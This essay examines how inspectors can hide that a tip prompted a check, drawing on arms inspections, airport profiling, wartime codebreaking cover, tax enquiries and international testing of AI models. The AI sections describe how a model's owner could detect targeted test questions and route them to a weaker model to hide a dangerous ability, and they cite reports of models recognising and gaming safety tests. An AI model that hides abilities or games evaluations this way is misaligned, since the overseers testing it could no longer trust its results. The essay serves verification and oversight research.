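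A recorded yes would be five times as likely from a worker who had reported harassment as from one who had not. If the records leaked, a supervisor who saw a 10% chance that a particular victim had reported him would raise that estimate to 36% after seeing the victim's yes. An informant at plant 37 would get the same protection if inspectors visited 20 of the 100 plants each year. To match it across all its fourth-category plants, the OPCW would need about 890 inspections a year instead of the 137 it made in 2024. Each cover visit needs a team of inspectors, whereas adding a false yes to a database takes almost no effort.

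Inspectors also have to protect the informant later, when they choose whom to inspect. Richter and Kusner point out that garbling a report when someone submits it hides the message, whereas an organisation under audit can see that it was chosen. Boudreau and colleagues leave open how managers should act on garbled reports, but suggest mild steps, such as sending a supervisor to a training seminar, because firing somebody on such weak evidence would be unfair. A routine inspection is similarly mild, but nobody in Bangladesh tested whether even a mild response would frighten workers back into silence.

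Cover could also attract malicious reports. Workers with at least eight years of schooling were eligible for promotion to supervisor, so they had the most to gain from a false accusation. The researchers found no consistent sign that these workers accounted for the increase in reports. This is only slightly reassuring for an inspectorate, because a rival government may have much stronger reasons to send a false tip.

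When the number of random checks is fixed, an extra check can reveal that there was a tip. In the survey, the researchers fixed the number of automatic yeses at two in every block of ten answers. This made their estimates more precise but gave workers less protection against a leak, because three yeses in a block would prove that at least one was genuine. Similarly, if an inspectorate makes nine random visits every year and adds a tenth only when it has a tip, the tenth visit reveals the tip. A visit prompted by a tip should replace a random one so that the total stays the same.

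### What does a search tell an attacker?

Airport screening lets attackers find out what the authorities suspect before doing anything illegal. In 1999 the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced CAPS, a computer system that compared passengers with a secret profile of likely terrorists. It picked some for a closer search because they fitted the profile, and a few more at random. Passengers could see that they were being searched, however. Charles Simonyi, then Microsoft's chief architect, realised that his airline had singled him out after security staff unpacked his hand luggage on flight after flight.

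Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, argued that a terrorist group could defeat passenger profiling by sending members on ordinary flights without weapons and noting which of them staff searched. A member who had not been searched after several flights probably didn't fit the profile, and the group could then send that person on the real attack.

In their example, an airport can search 8% of passengers closely. It can choose all of them at random, or choose 6% by profile and 2% at random. A close search catches an armed attacker 75% of the time and the basic check 25% of the time. With purely random selection, the chance of catching the attacker is

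0.08 × 0.75 + 0.92 × 0.25 = 29%.

If the group has found a member whom the profile never selects, only the random 2% of searches can reach that person, and the chance of an arrest falls to 26%. The profile works well against an attacker who makes no trial flights. If it had a 40% chance of selecting that attacker, the chance of an arrest would be 46%.

Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated 7,000 attacks for each combination of assumptions about passengers' scores and the number of trial flights. The profiling system caught fewer attackers than random selection if a member had to complete four trial flights without a search, and the profile was useless if the member had to complete six. More accurate profiles made little difference. The real scores were confidential, so the simulation shows a weakness in the design but not how often anyone could have exploited it.

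In this argument, random searches mean that an attacker who has learned to avoid the profile still risks being searched. They also give a passenger who is searched an innocent explanation, though a weak one. Suppose an attacker thinks there is an even chance that he fits the profile and that the system always selects people who do. With 2% random selection, one search would make him 98% sure that he fits it. The White House commission that recommended the random searches gave fairness as its reason, because it wanted to avoid singling out any one group.

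Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied that trial flights can also discourage an attack. They objected that Chakrabarti and Strauss had assumed an unlimited supply of terrorists, whose risk ratings were independent of one another, and had ignored the possibility that bad news would make a group give up. Their model gives an attacker's chance of success as

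(1 − C)(1 − r)(1 − p₁) + [C + (1 − C)r](1 − p₂).

C is the chance that the profile selects the attacker, r is the share of other passengers searched at random, p₁ is the chance that a basic check finds the weapon, and p₂ is the chance that a close search finds it.

In their example, C is 60%, p₁ is 20%, p₂ is 85%, and there are no random searches. An attacker who makes no trial flight has a 41% chance of success. Suppose instead that he makes one, and will attack only if he then thinks his chance of success is at least 25%. If staff search him on the trial flight, he knows that he fits the profile and would have only a 15% chance, so he gives up. If they don't search him, he attacks and has an 80% chance of success. His overall chance of attacking and succeeding is 0.40 × 0.80 = 32%, lower than the 41% without a trial.

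Adding random searches to this example can help or hurt. If staff also search 20% of the other passengers at random, the overall chance of a successful attack falls from 32% to 21%. But suppose a slightly bolder attacker will go ahead with a 20% chance of success. Without random searches, he still gives up if staff search him on the trial flight. With random searches, he knows that search could have been random, so he puts his chance of success at 21% and attacks anyway. This raises the overall chance of a successful attack from 32% to 36%.

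The same conflict arises in arms inspections. A government may abandon its secret work if it realises that a tip prompted the visit, and may carry on if it thinks the visit was random. Carrying on helps inspectors who expect to return and collect better evidence, but it is harmful if they are unlikely to get another chance before the weapon is ready.

A state can make trial runs too. It could do harmless but suspicious-looking work at several plants, see which ones inspectors visit, and do the forbidden work elsewhere. But it would learn much more slowly than a terrorist group, because a passenger can take four flights in a month, while an average plant in the OPCW's draw may go decades without an inspection. Nuclear inspectors visit some plants often enough for a state to learn faster, but moving an enrichment plant is much harder than sending a different passenger.

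Both papers recommend improving the basic check that everyone goes through. In Chakrabarti and Strauss's example, improving that check's detection rate from 25% to 40% would raise the chance of catching an attacker under random selection from 29% to 43%. More thorough routine inspections would similarly catch more violations at plants where inspectors have no tip.

### Did wartime cover stories fool the enemy?

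The best-known cover story for secret intelligence comes from the Second World War. By the usual account, when the British learned an enemy supply convoy's location from decoded messages, they flew a reconnaissance aircraft over it before attacking, so that the crews would see the aircraft and blame it for the attack. *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability* (2026) treats this kind of independent justification as a general requirement for acting on a secret message.

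The aircraft explained the attack, but the enemy could still ask why it had appeared over that convoy. Suppose an Italian officer thought there was a 10% chance of a leak, and the British always sent an aircraft when they had a decoded message. If ordinary patrols found half of all convoys anyway, seeing an aircraft would raise his estimate to 18%. If they found one in ten, it would rise to 53%. The cover story therefore depended on flights that had nothing to do with codebreaking. An inspectorate that cites a commercial satellite photograph as its reason to visit a warehouse has the same problem, because the host may ask why anyone was studying that warehouse.

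The wider effort to protect the codebreaking largely succeeded. Harry Hinsley worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. In *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1993), he described strict rules on who could receive decoded messages and how they could use them. He judged that these precautions had worked, although the Germans held inquiries from time to time.

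The losses that might have exposed the secret were large. According to Hinsley's 1992 lecture of the same name, attacks guided by decoded messages helped sink 45% of the cargo that sailed to Rommel's army in October 1942. The British had been reading the Italian shipping cipher since mid-1941, and the number of messages they decoded rose from 600 in July 1941 to 4,000 a year later. The continued use of the cipher is good evidence that the enemy had not identified the leak, but it doesn't show how much the reconnaissance flights contributed to that.

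Hinsley said the main reason the Germans never discovered the codebreaking was their confidence in their machines. The Italians sometimes warned them that Allied behaviour suggested somebody was reading German ciphers. By his account, the Germans answered, "Pooh, pooh, we are alright!" The Italians were right, although the Allies were also getting information from Italy's own shipping cipher.

The German navy was also suspicious. In September 1941 Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, noticed that convoys were avoiding his patrol lines and said the code might be compromised. According to an article published by the Naval Submarine League, an American association, the naval staff replied that "a penetration of our cipher does not come into question". It still ordered an investigation and extra security measures. When the Allies rerouted a convoy, they had no attack to explain, but Dönitz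 could still see that his submarines were finding fewer ships.

Real technical advances gave the Allies further cover for their codebreaking. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of the Atlantic* describes how the Germans spent months looking for the cause of Allied successes after a new type of radar was introduced. They considered infra-red detectors, and in the summer of 1943 became obsessed with the idea that the Allies were detecting stray radiation. By then, better radar, more aircraft and stronger convoy escorts were all helping to sink U-boats, so German investigators had less reason to conclude that their codes had been broken.

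Like a state hiding a weapons programme, German and Italian commanders knew which routes and plans they had tried to keep secret. They could also see the aircraft, the attacks and their overall losses. But the Germans started out very confident that nobody could read their ciphers, while a state with a secret weapons programme usually expects spies. Wartime cover may have worked largely because the Germans suspected so little at the start.

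The Italian warnings also show that people can suspect a leak without finding its source. That gives a real informant some protection, but it can endanger others. Security officers at plant 37 who correctly conclude that somebody talked may arrest the wrong engineer.

### Why tax officials don't say who was chosen at random

Tax checks come closer to routine arms inspections, because they cover many people who may have done nothing wrong. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, chooses most enquiries according to risk and a very small proportion at random. HMRC's *Enquiry Manual* tells officers to work random cases "in exactly the same way" as full enquiries based on risk, and to make no distinction between them when dealing with taxpayers or their accountants. It also says that officers must not tell people that their enquiry is random.

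This is the clearest documented example of an authority deliberately making random and targeted checks look alike. The rule covers what officials say about why they chose a case and how they behave afterward. Arms inspectors would likewise need to behave the same way on site in random and targeted inspections.

In December 2000 a member of Parliament asked why Britain's tax authority, then called the Inland Revenue, gave no reasons for its investigations. Dawn Primarolo, a Treasury minister, replied that a return might be chosen at random or after an assessment of risk, and that revealing which would make the selection methods less effective in future (Hansard, 2000).

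She did not mention informants. The policy protects them, because a tip can help make a case look risky, but its stated purpose is to stop taxpayers from learning how the authority chooses cases. Officially, the random cases are used to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, improve risk assessments, and check people who seem low-risk. HMRC has withheld part of its guidance on random enquiries from the public, so the published reasons may be incomplete.

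The random cases alone provide little cover. Suppose HMRC opened random enquiries into one return in 1,000 and always acted on a tip. A tax evader who thought there was a 1% chance somebody had informed on him would raise that estimate to 91% when an enquiry began. If computer checks of ordinary tax data led to another nine enquiries per 1,000 returns, the estimate would rise to only 50%. These rates are invented, but they show why enquiries based on ordinary data can hide a tip better than a small random sample. The OPCW's frequent inspections of Schedule 2 plants have the same advantage.

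Taxpayers try to work out why HMRC chose them. McLaughlin (2024), in *No (HMRC) tip-off!*, an article for tax advisers, says that speculation is the natural reaction and that HMRC normally opens an enquiry because it has information that something is wrong. A taxpayer who has cheated knows which entry is false, so if the first letter asks only about that entry, HMRC's silence about how it chose the case will do little to reassure him. There appear to be no published figures on how often taxpayers guess correctly.

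HMRC can keep its reasons for opening an enquiry secret because the law does not require it to have any. In *JJ Management Consulting LLP & Ors v Revenue And Customs Respondents*, the Court of Appeal noted that officers may open enquiries as random checks and need no "reasoned basis" for doing so. New START gave inspectors similar freedom, while the IAEA has less. A state can also obstruct an inspection in ways that a taxpayer cannot.

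Inspectorates could still copy the rule against telling people that their case is random. If officers told every randomly selected taxpayer that the check was random, anyone who wasn't told would know that HMRC had another reason for checking them. The same would happen if the IAEA told only some hosts that their inspection was random. The drawback of telling nobody is that innocent hosts must go through an inspection without learning that nobody suspects them.

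## Could a random test battery hide what is suspected of an AI model?

A tax officer whose first letter asks about the one false entry reveals the suspicion behind the enquiry, whatever the official reason for it. Testing an AI model consists almost entirely of asking questions, so a tester acting on a tip constantly risks revealing what they suspect.

Suppose two states agree to test each other's most capable models for dangerous abilities. So far, such agreements exist only as proposals. Each state's developers want to keep their models secret, so the tester sends in questions, and the owner, who can read them all, runs the model on its own computers and returns the answers.

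Suppose an informant reports that the owner has secretly trained its model to attack the software that controls power grids. If the tester sends 200 questions about power grids, the owner learns what the tester suspects. The details of the questions may also reveal the source of the suspicion. A question about one manufacturer's equipment, for example, may point to the small team that worked on it.

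The owner could then look for the informant. It could also hide the ability by adding a filter that sends every question about power grids to a weaker version of the model, which would be much faster than moving equipment out of a factory. By Aumann and Maschler's reasoning, a tip that the other side can neutralise so easily is worth concealing.

The tester could try to hide its suspicion with a random test battery, a set of questions drawn by chance from a large bank. It would write the bank, covering many subjects, before it had any tip. Almost every battery would then include some questions about power grids. Most of the other questions would be filler tests, included mainly to hide the ones that matter.

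### A battery of 1,000 questions

Suppose the bank holds 100,000 questions, 2,000 on each of 50 subjects, and the tester draws 1,000 of them at random. The expected number on power grids is 20, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 4.4.

In about seven batteries out of ten, the number would be between 16 and 24.

A tester with a tip would like to ask more questions about the suspected subject. If it asked 60, the owner would see a count nine standard deviations above the average and know that it was not chance. Asking 25 is much safer. Chance alone produces 25 or more about 15% of the time, so seven or eight of the 50 subjects would normally have that many.

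A tip might lead the tester to weight the draw so that the expected number of questions on power grids rises from 20 to 25. A battery with exactly 25 is only 1.8 times as likely with such a tip as without one, so an owner who thought there was a 10% chance of a tip would raise that estimate to 17%. But the five extra questions add little precision. If the model can answer half of all questions on the subject, the standard error of its measured score is 11 percentage points with 20 questions, 10 with 25 and 6.5 with 60.

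As with plant 37, the owner is harder to fool than an outsider. Thirty questions on power grids wouldn't make an outsider suspicious, because the most heavily tested of 50 subjects usually has about that many. The owner looks only at power grids, and chance produces 30 or more questions on that subject about 2% of the time. If the weighted draw produced 30, the owner's suspicion would rise to 39%.

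The tester could hide its interest completely by giving every subject 60 questions, because the battery would then be the same with or without a tip. That would take 3,000 questions instead of 1,000, but the extra computing cost would be small for a government. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, cost $6.12 per task on some short hacking tests. At that price, the 2,000 extra questions would cost about $12,000.

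Good questions are scarcer than computing time. The institute's full set of short hacking tasks has 96 entries, while the larger battery needs 60 questions on each of 50 subjects, or 3,000 in all. If each question took an expert ten hours to write, the battery would take about 17 working years. The owner can also read every question the tester sends and train its next model on them. After ten random batteries of 3,000 questions, the owner would have seen about a quarter of the bank, compared with a tenth after ten batteries of 1,000.

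### The square-root rule

A tester could instead make the whole battery larger and hope to hide more extra questions in it. Let N be the number of questions, p the share that would normally concern the suspected subject, and z the number of standard deviations by which the tester is willing to exceed the average. Then

extra questions = z × √(N × p × (1 − p)).

Five extra questions in a battery of 1,000 give a z of 1.13. To double the number of extra questions at the same z, the tester has to quadruple the battery.

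| Questions in the battery | Expected on each subject | Standard deviation | Extra questions as well hidden as 5 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 16,000 | 320 | 17.7 | 20 |
| 64,000 | 1,280 | 35.4 | 40 |

To hide 40 extra questions on power grids, the tester needs a battery that already contains 1,280 questions on that subject, and with that many it doesn't need the extra 40. A larger battery therefore helps mainly by making extra questions unnecessary. A purely random draw of 3,000 questions includes about 60 on power grids, and the model's owner can't tell from that number whether the tester had a tip.

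The same limit applies over time. If the tester adds five questions on power grids to each of four batteries of 1,000, the owner can pool the batteries and count about 100 such questions where it expected 80. The combined likelihood ratio is about 11, which raises the owner's suspicion of targeting from 10% to 54%. To stay as well hidden as after one battery, the tester could add only ten questions across all four, rather than 20.

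Researchers found a similar rule in steganography, which hides messages inside innocent-looking files. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) explains that a file four times as large can hide a message only twice as long at the same risk of detection. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) attributes the rule to the statistics of hypothesis testing. Random variation grows with the square root of the amount of data, so anything meant to pass as random variation can't grow faster than that without becoming easier to detect.

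*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) notes that the rule holds only under certain assumptions, and that in some models the hidden message can grow in direct proportion to the size of the file. One reason, the paper on jammers suggests, is that a sender who can rewrite the file is not limited to the variation already in it.

A tester writes its own batteries, so it can make ordinary ones more uneven. Suppose every battery still has 1,000 questions, with 60 on each of ten randomly chosen subjects and ten on each of the other 40. Without a tip, power grids have a 20% chance of being among the ten. If a tip makes their inclusion certain, the likelihood ratio is 5 and suspicion rises to 36%. If the tip only triples their chance to 60%, suspicion rises to 25%.

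This plan gives the tester 60 questions on the suspected subject without enlarging the battery, and doubling the battery would double that number. But the owner becomes more suspicious than it would after five extra questions, and most subjects get only a light check.

Some tips can be checked with a single question. If only one question in the bank of 100,000 would expose the secret ability, a random battery of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including it. Adding it by hand whenever there is a tip makes it 100 times as likely to appear with a tip as without one. Its appearance then raises the owner's suspicion to 92%, as long as the owner knows which question matters. If 200 questions in the bank would each expose the ability, 87% of random batteries include at least one of them, so seeing one raises suspicion to only 11%. A random battery would also probably find the ability without any tip.

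### What a question gives away

A random draw can provide cover only for questions that were already in the bank. If the tester receives a tip about a flaw in one make of control device and writes a new question about it, the owner may recognise a detail that only its own staff knew. A visit to an undeclared site has the same problem. The tester could freeze the bank in advance and prove it with a cryptographic commitment like those suggested for the OPCW's draw, but it then couldn't use the most specific details in the tip.

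Equal numbers of questions can also hide very unequal effort. The British institute's hacking tests include "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests mathematics partly with problems from student competitions, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Anyone who saw both tests could tell which subject worried the testers more.

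Those two institutes reveal nothing secret this way, because they have said publicly that they are concerned about hacking. But a tester with a secret tip about power grids would reveal it by building a realistic simulated grid and writing only multiple-choice questions on the other 49 subjects. To avoid this, the tester would have to build equally elaborate tests on many subjects, and building them would cost far more than running them.

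An owner that runs the model can also see how much effort the tester puts into each task. In the British tests, models had five attempts at each short task and up to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) per attempt. On "The Last Ones", the limit was 100 million tokens. If the tester allowed more attempts or tokens only for tasks about power grids, the owner would notice.

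Requests to remove safeguards can be just as revealing. When CAISI measured the abilities of leading American models, it used versions without some of the companies' usual protections, so that refusals would not lower the scores. If a tester asked a foreign owner to turn off only the filter for attacks on power grids, the request would reveal what the tester suspected. The tester could avoid this by asking the owner to turn off every filter.

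Follow-up questions are harder to disguise, because a tester who gets a surprisingly good answer wants to ask more. If the tester follows up only on power grids, a random first round won't hide its interest in them. It could fix a rule in advance, such as asking ten more questions on any subject where the model scores unusually well. If chance triggered the rule on one subject in 20, an average battery would lead to two or three sets of follow-ups. The tester could then point to the model's answers as the reason it had returned to power grids.

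When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, it committed to its benchmarks beforehand so that it could not choose them based on the results. Keeping to such a plan also stops a tester from revealing its suspicions through last-minute changes, but the tester can't follow up an unexpected result unless the plan allows for it.

### Did decoy web searches stay hidden?

No one appears to have tested whether a model's owner can pick out the important questions in a battery. The closest evidence comes from web searches. The browser plug-in TrackMeNot sends random searches in the user's name to hide the genuine ones from a search engine. *TrackMeNot* (2011) describes the aim as making genuine and decoy searches indistinguishable. It also describes a weaker goal, under which the search engine could work out the user's broad topics but not which searches within them were genuine. Meeting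 only the weaker goal would be little help to a tester, who usually needs to hide the broad topic.

In *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, Peddinti and Saxena tested the TrackMeNot plug-in with real searches by 60 people, taken from logs that the internet company AOL had made public. They replayed one month of each person's searches in a browser running the plug-in. They then trained standard classification programs on the person's previous two months of searches and on a separate sample of decoys. The programs identified 48.88% of the genuine searches on average and misclassified only 0.02% of the decoys as genuine.

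The programs were therefore about 2,400 times as likely to mark a search as genuine if it was genuine than if it was not. Even if only one search in 100 came from the user, a marked search would have a 96% chance of being genuine. The programs found every genuine search by some users but fewer than 10% of those by others.

Sending more decoys did not reliably make real searches harder to find. In a trial with one user's searches, the best program found 56.25% of them at all five decoy rates, up to ten a minute, but a simpler program did much worse at the two highest rates. The words of the searches were more revealing than their timing, and in a trial with two users, adding the time of each search generally made the programs less accurate.

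Other researchers also got past this kind of cover. *It wasn't me! Plausible Deniability in Web Search* (2016) describes an attack that compared each search with what was already known about the user. It identified 45.3% of searches made with TrackMeNot and 51.6% of those made with GooPIR, another decoy tool. *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all* (2012) found that grouping searches by meaning could separate some of the genuine ones from the noise. According to Houssiau et al. in *Web Privacy*, Balsa and colleagues reviewed such tools and concluded that all those they examined were flawed. Some developers replied that they meant the tools more as a protest against data collection than as strong protection.

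These users' genuine searches tend to differ from the decoys, because a person makes the searches for their own reasons while a program generates the decoys. A tester of AI models has an advantage here, since it can draw both its important questions and its filler tests from the same bank. If the same people wrote all the questions before the tip arrived, the wording should not show which ones matter.

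But the owner has advantages too. It can study the tester's earlier batteries and published benchmarks, much as the search engine studied each user's history. When Peddinti and Saxena trained their programs on a different person's searches, the programs identified none of the user's genuine searches. A tester is therefore better protected if its earlier questions have stayed private. The owner also has a far better classifier than Peddinti and Saxena had, because it can ask the model under test to sort the questions.

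The choice of decoys also seems to matter. The 2016 paper reports an experiment in which decoys on selected dull topics protected users better than randomly chosen ones. This gives some support for testing ten subjects in depth. Sixty questions each on water systems and railway signals would appear to reflect real concerns, and would hide an interest in power grids better than scattered questions about poetry and cooking.

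### Keeping the questions from the owner

An owner doesn't have to wait for a sign that the tester has had a tip. It could always send questions on its secret subject to a weaker model, and then hiding the tip behind a random battery would not help the tester at all. The tester might still detect a crude filter. If comparable models answered half the questions on power grids correctly and this one answered only two out of 20, a result that poor would happen by chance about once in 5,000 times. An owner that lowered the score only to the level of comparable models would leave no such clue. The model may also behave differently during tests without any help from the owner. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models now recognize tests nearly as often as American ones.

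If a model's developer can't read the questions, the tester needs neither random selection nor filler tests. This is already possible for some foreign models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In the July 2026 assessment, CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran the model on its own cloud servers instead of using the service offered by its developer, Z.ai. UK AISI notes that models run privately like this send no data back to their developers. A tester could ask such a model 10,000 questions about power grids, and the developer would learn nothing unless the tester published the results.

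CAISI did not give secrecy as its reason for running the model itself. Doing so also depends on whether and when the owner publishes the weights. In July, shortly before the weights of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, were due out, UK AISI and CAISI tested it jointly (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They ran only a selective set of hacking tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They did not explain further, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were also keeping private tests from the developer. They based their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on a single public benchmark of 41 tasks, and UK AISI planned to test it more fully once it had the weights.

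The following month, Z.ai postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An owner with something to hide could go further by publishing a version without the secret ability and keeping the full version for itself.

For models whose weights stay secret, special hardware could keep the owner from reading the test questions. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) considered security features built into AI chips, some of them already common, that can let a computer process data its operator cannot see. But the researchers warned of unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, such as suppliers that one side does not trust. The owner would have the machine in its own building and could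 spend months trying to break into it.

Software may help too. In its *Announcement* (2026), the American institute CAISI said it would work with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to run tests when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential. It gave national security as one possible reason. The agreement covers research, so it does not mean that a rival state's closed model can be tested this way yet.

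The two states could also run the model on neutral ground. Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that both sides could physically guard. The owner would bring the weights, and the tester would bring the questions and leave with the scores. Both sides would then watch technicians wipe the machines. The owner would probably want to limit how much the tester could take away, since many detailed answers could help a rival copy the model.

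| Where the model runs | Can the owner read the questions? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's ordinary computers | Yes | The choice of questions can reveal a tip |
| Tester's computers | No | The owner must release the weights |
| Owner's computers with secure chips | Not unless it breaks the security | Unsolved technical problems |
| A jointly guarded cluster | Not if the guarding works | States would have to build and trust it |

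With any of these methods, the tester needs to know that it has the model the owner really uses. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint and timestamp for all data entering or leaving a data centre. If the tester later asks, the owner must show that the work it declared matches the fingerprints. This works like the electronic mailbox at nuclear fuel plants.

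The request itself could still reveal a tip. Suppose an informant says that the owner ran a forbidden training job on a particular night, and the tester asks for that night's records. If the tester normally checks 36 randomly chosen days a year, the likelihood ratio is about 10 and the owner's suspicion of a tip rises to 53%, the same as after a visit to plant 37. More frequent checks would cost much less here than in a chemical plant if computers could do most of the comparison. The tester could then check every day, so its choice of dates would reveal nothing.

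### How governments test models now

Government institutes currently give models a more or less fixed set of tests. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. For GLM-5.2, it added tests of safeguards, including questions about biology, and tests of whether attackers could hijack the model while it worked with emails and documents. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) notes that CAISI published a separate assessment of that model's hacking ability in September.

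None of the published descriptions mentions choosing test topics at random, but a fixed set of topics can hide a tip better than a random one. If every leading model gets the same hacking tests, the owner of one model can't infer from them whether there was a tip. The likelihood ratio is 1, as it is for a plant that inspectors visit every year. However, a fixed set hides only tips about topics already on the list. If a tip led the tester to add tests on power grids for one country's models, the owner would have good reason to ask why.

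Changes to the list of tests are easier to explain when they follow public events. CAISI's May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro included one hacking benchmark. Its July assessment of GLM-5.2 added a second, which measures how far a model gets in building an attack on Chrome's JavaScript software. The extra test had an obvious public explanation, because in April two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen.

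Whether or not they have a tip about a model, the institutes keep some questions private because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, which makes the test a fairer measure of its ability. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's own set, which included non-public tests, it performed like one released about eight months earlier. On PortBench, a private software test, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

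CAISI's tests of American models are closer to the case in which the owner can read the questions. CAISI sent its questions to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. It has worked with both companies on security testing, and in May 2026 it reached testing agreements with three more developers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). These companies cooperate voluntarily, and CAISI has less reason to hide its interests from them than from a rival state.

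A developer's employee could still tell a government tester that the company has covered up a dangerous ability. If the next battery concentrates on that ability and the company can see the questions, its managers may look for whoever reported it. Richter and Kusner modelled a similar situation, but here the auditor's choice of questions, and not only its choice of company, may expose the informant. Routine tests on the same subjects at every company would protect the employee better than a special battery.

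### Random checks in plans for AI agreements

Plans for verifying AI agreements include random and surprise checks, but none appears to propose using them to hide the existence of a tip. The checks are meant to catch violations, and most of them cover computer chips and data centres rather than test questions.

The clearest use of random selection is in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which proposes "Random Return Requests". An exporter would ask a foreign buyer at short notice to send back certain chips, to show that the buyer still had them. If a buyer had secretly passed on 2% of its chips, a request for 100 chosen at random would have an 87% chance of including at least one missing chip. The paper lists the method as new and less invasive than sending inspectors to the site.

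Such requests could also hide a tip, particularly one about a group of chips. Suppose a buyer has 10,000 chips, the exporter normally asks for 100, and an informant says that the buyer has moved a rack of 64 to a military laboratory. A request that includes a particular chip from the rack would be 100 times as likely if a tip had named that chip as it would be without a tip. But a random request would include at least one of the 64 about 47% of the time. If the exporter only makes sure to include some chip from the rack, such a request is 2.1 times as likely with a tip as without one, and the buyer's suspicion of a tip rises from 10% to 19%. The exporter would still have to ask for 100 chips in total, since a 101st would stand out.

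Proposals for inspecting data centres rely more on surprise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that periodic or surprise visits are already feasible, but that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also describes a stricter scheme by Brundage and colleagues, with short-notice visits and destructive tests on samples of hardware. Brundage and colleagues considered their highest level of checking "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Technicians who normally cut open a random sample of chips could include a suspect one without drawing much attention, provided that the sample was a large share of the total.

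Inspectors would learn less from a tip if they already monitored a data centre continuously. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that both sides jointly watch everything that enters or leaves a data centre, especially chips, and predicts that this will be feasible within two years. Inspectors could also install cameras inside. If the cameras always record every room, the owner can't tell which recording an inspector watches most closely. Taking samples from every plant and testing them in the inspectorate's own laboratory hides suspicions in a similar way.

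Other plans rely on declarations and technical limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require operators to declare what their chips are doing, and could limit the chips' speed and the connections between them. Limits that apply to every data centre don't reveal which ones are under suspicion, but inspectors would still have to choose where to look for cheating.

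The plans give less detail on how rival states would check each other. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) acknowledges that it does not cover how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement, and that active concealment needs more study. A state that is hiding something is also the most likely to study the inspectors' choices for signs of a leak.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues come closest to the problem because they combine technical checks with secret information. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, including whistleblower programmes and national intelligence, and consider how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments. But the layers stop being independent if inspectors use one to direct another. If a whistleblower names a cluster and inspectors ask for its records the next day, the technical check may find the violation but also lead the state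 to the whistleblower.
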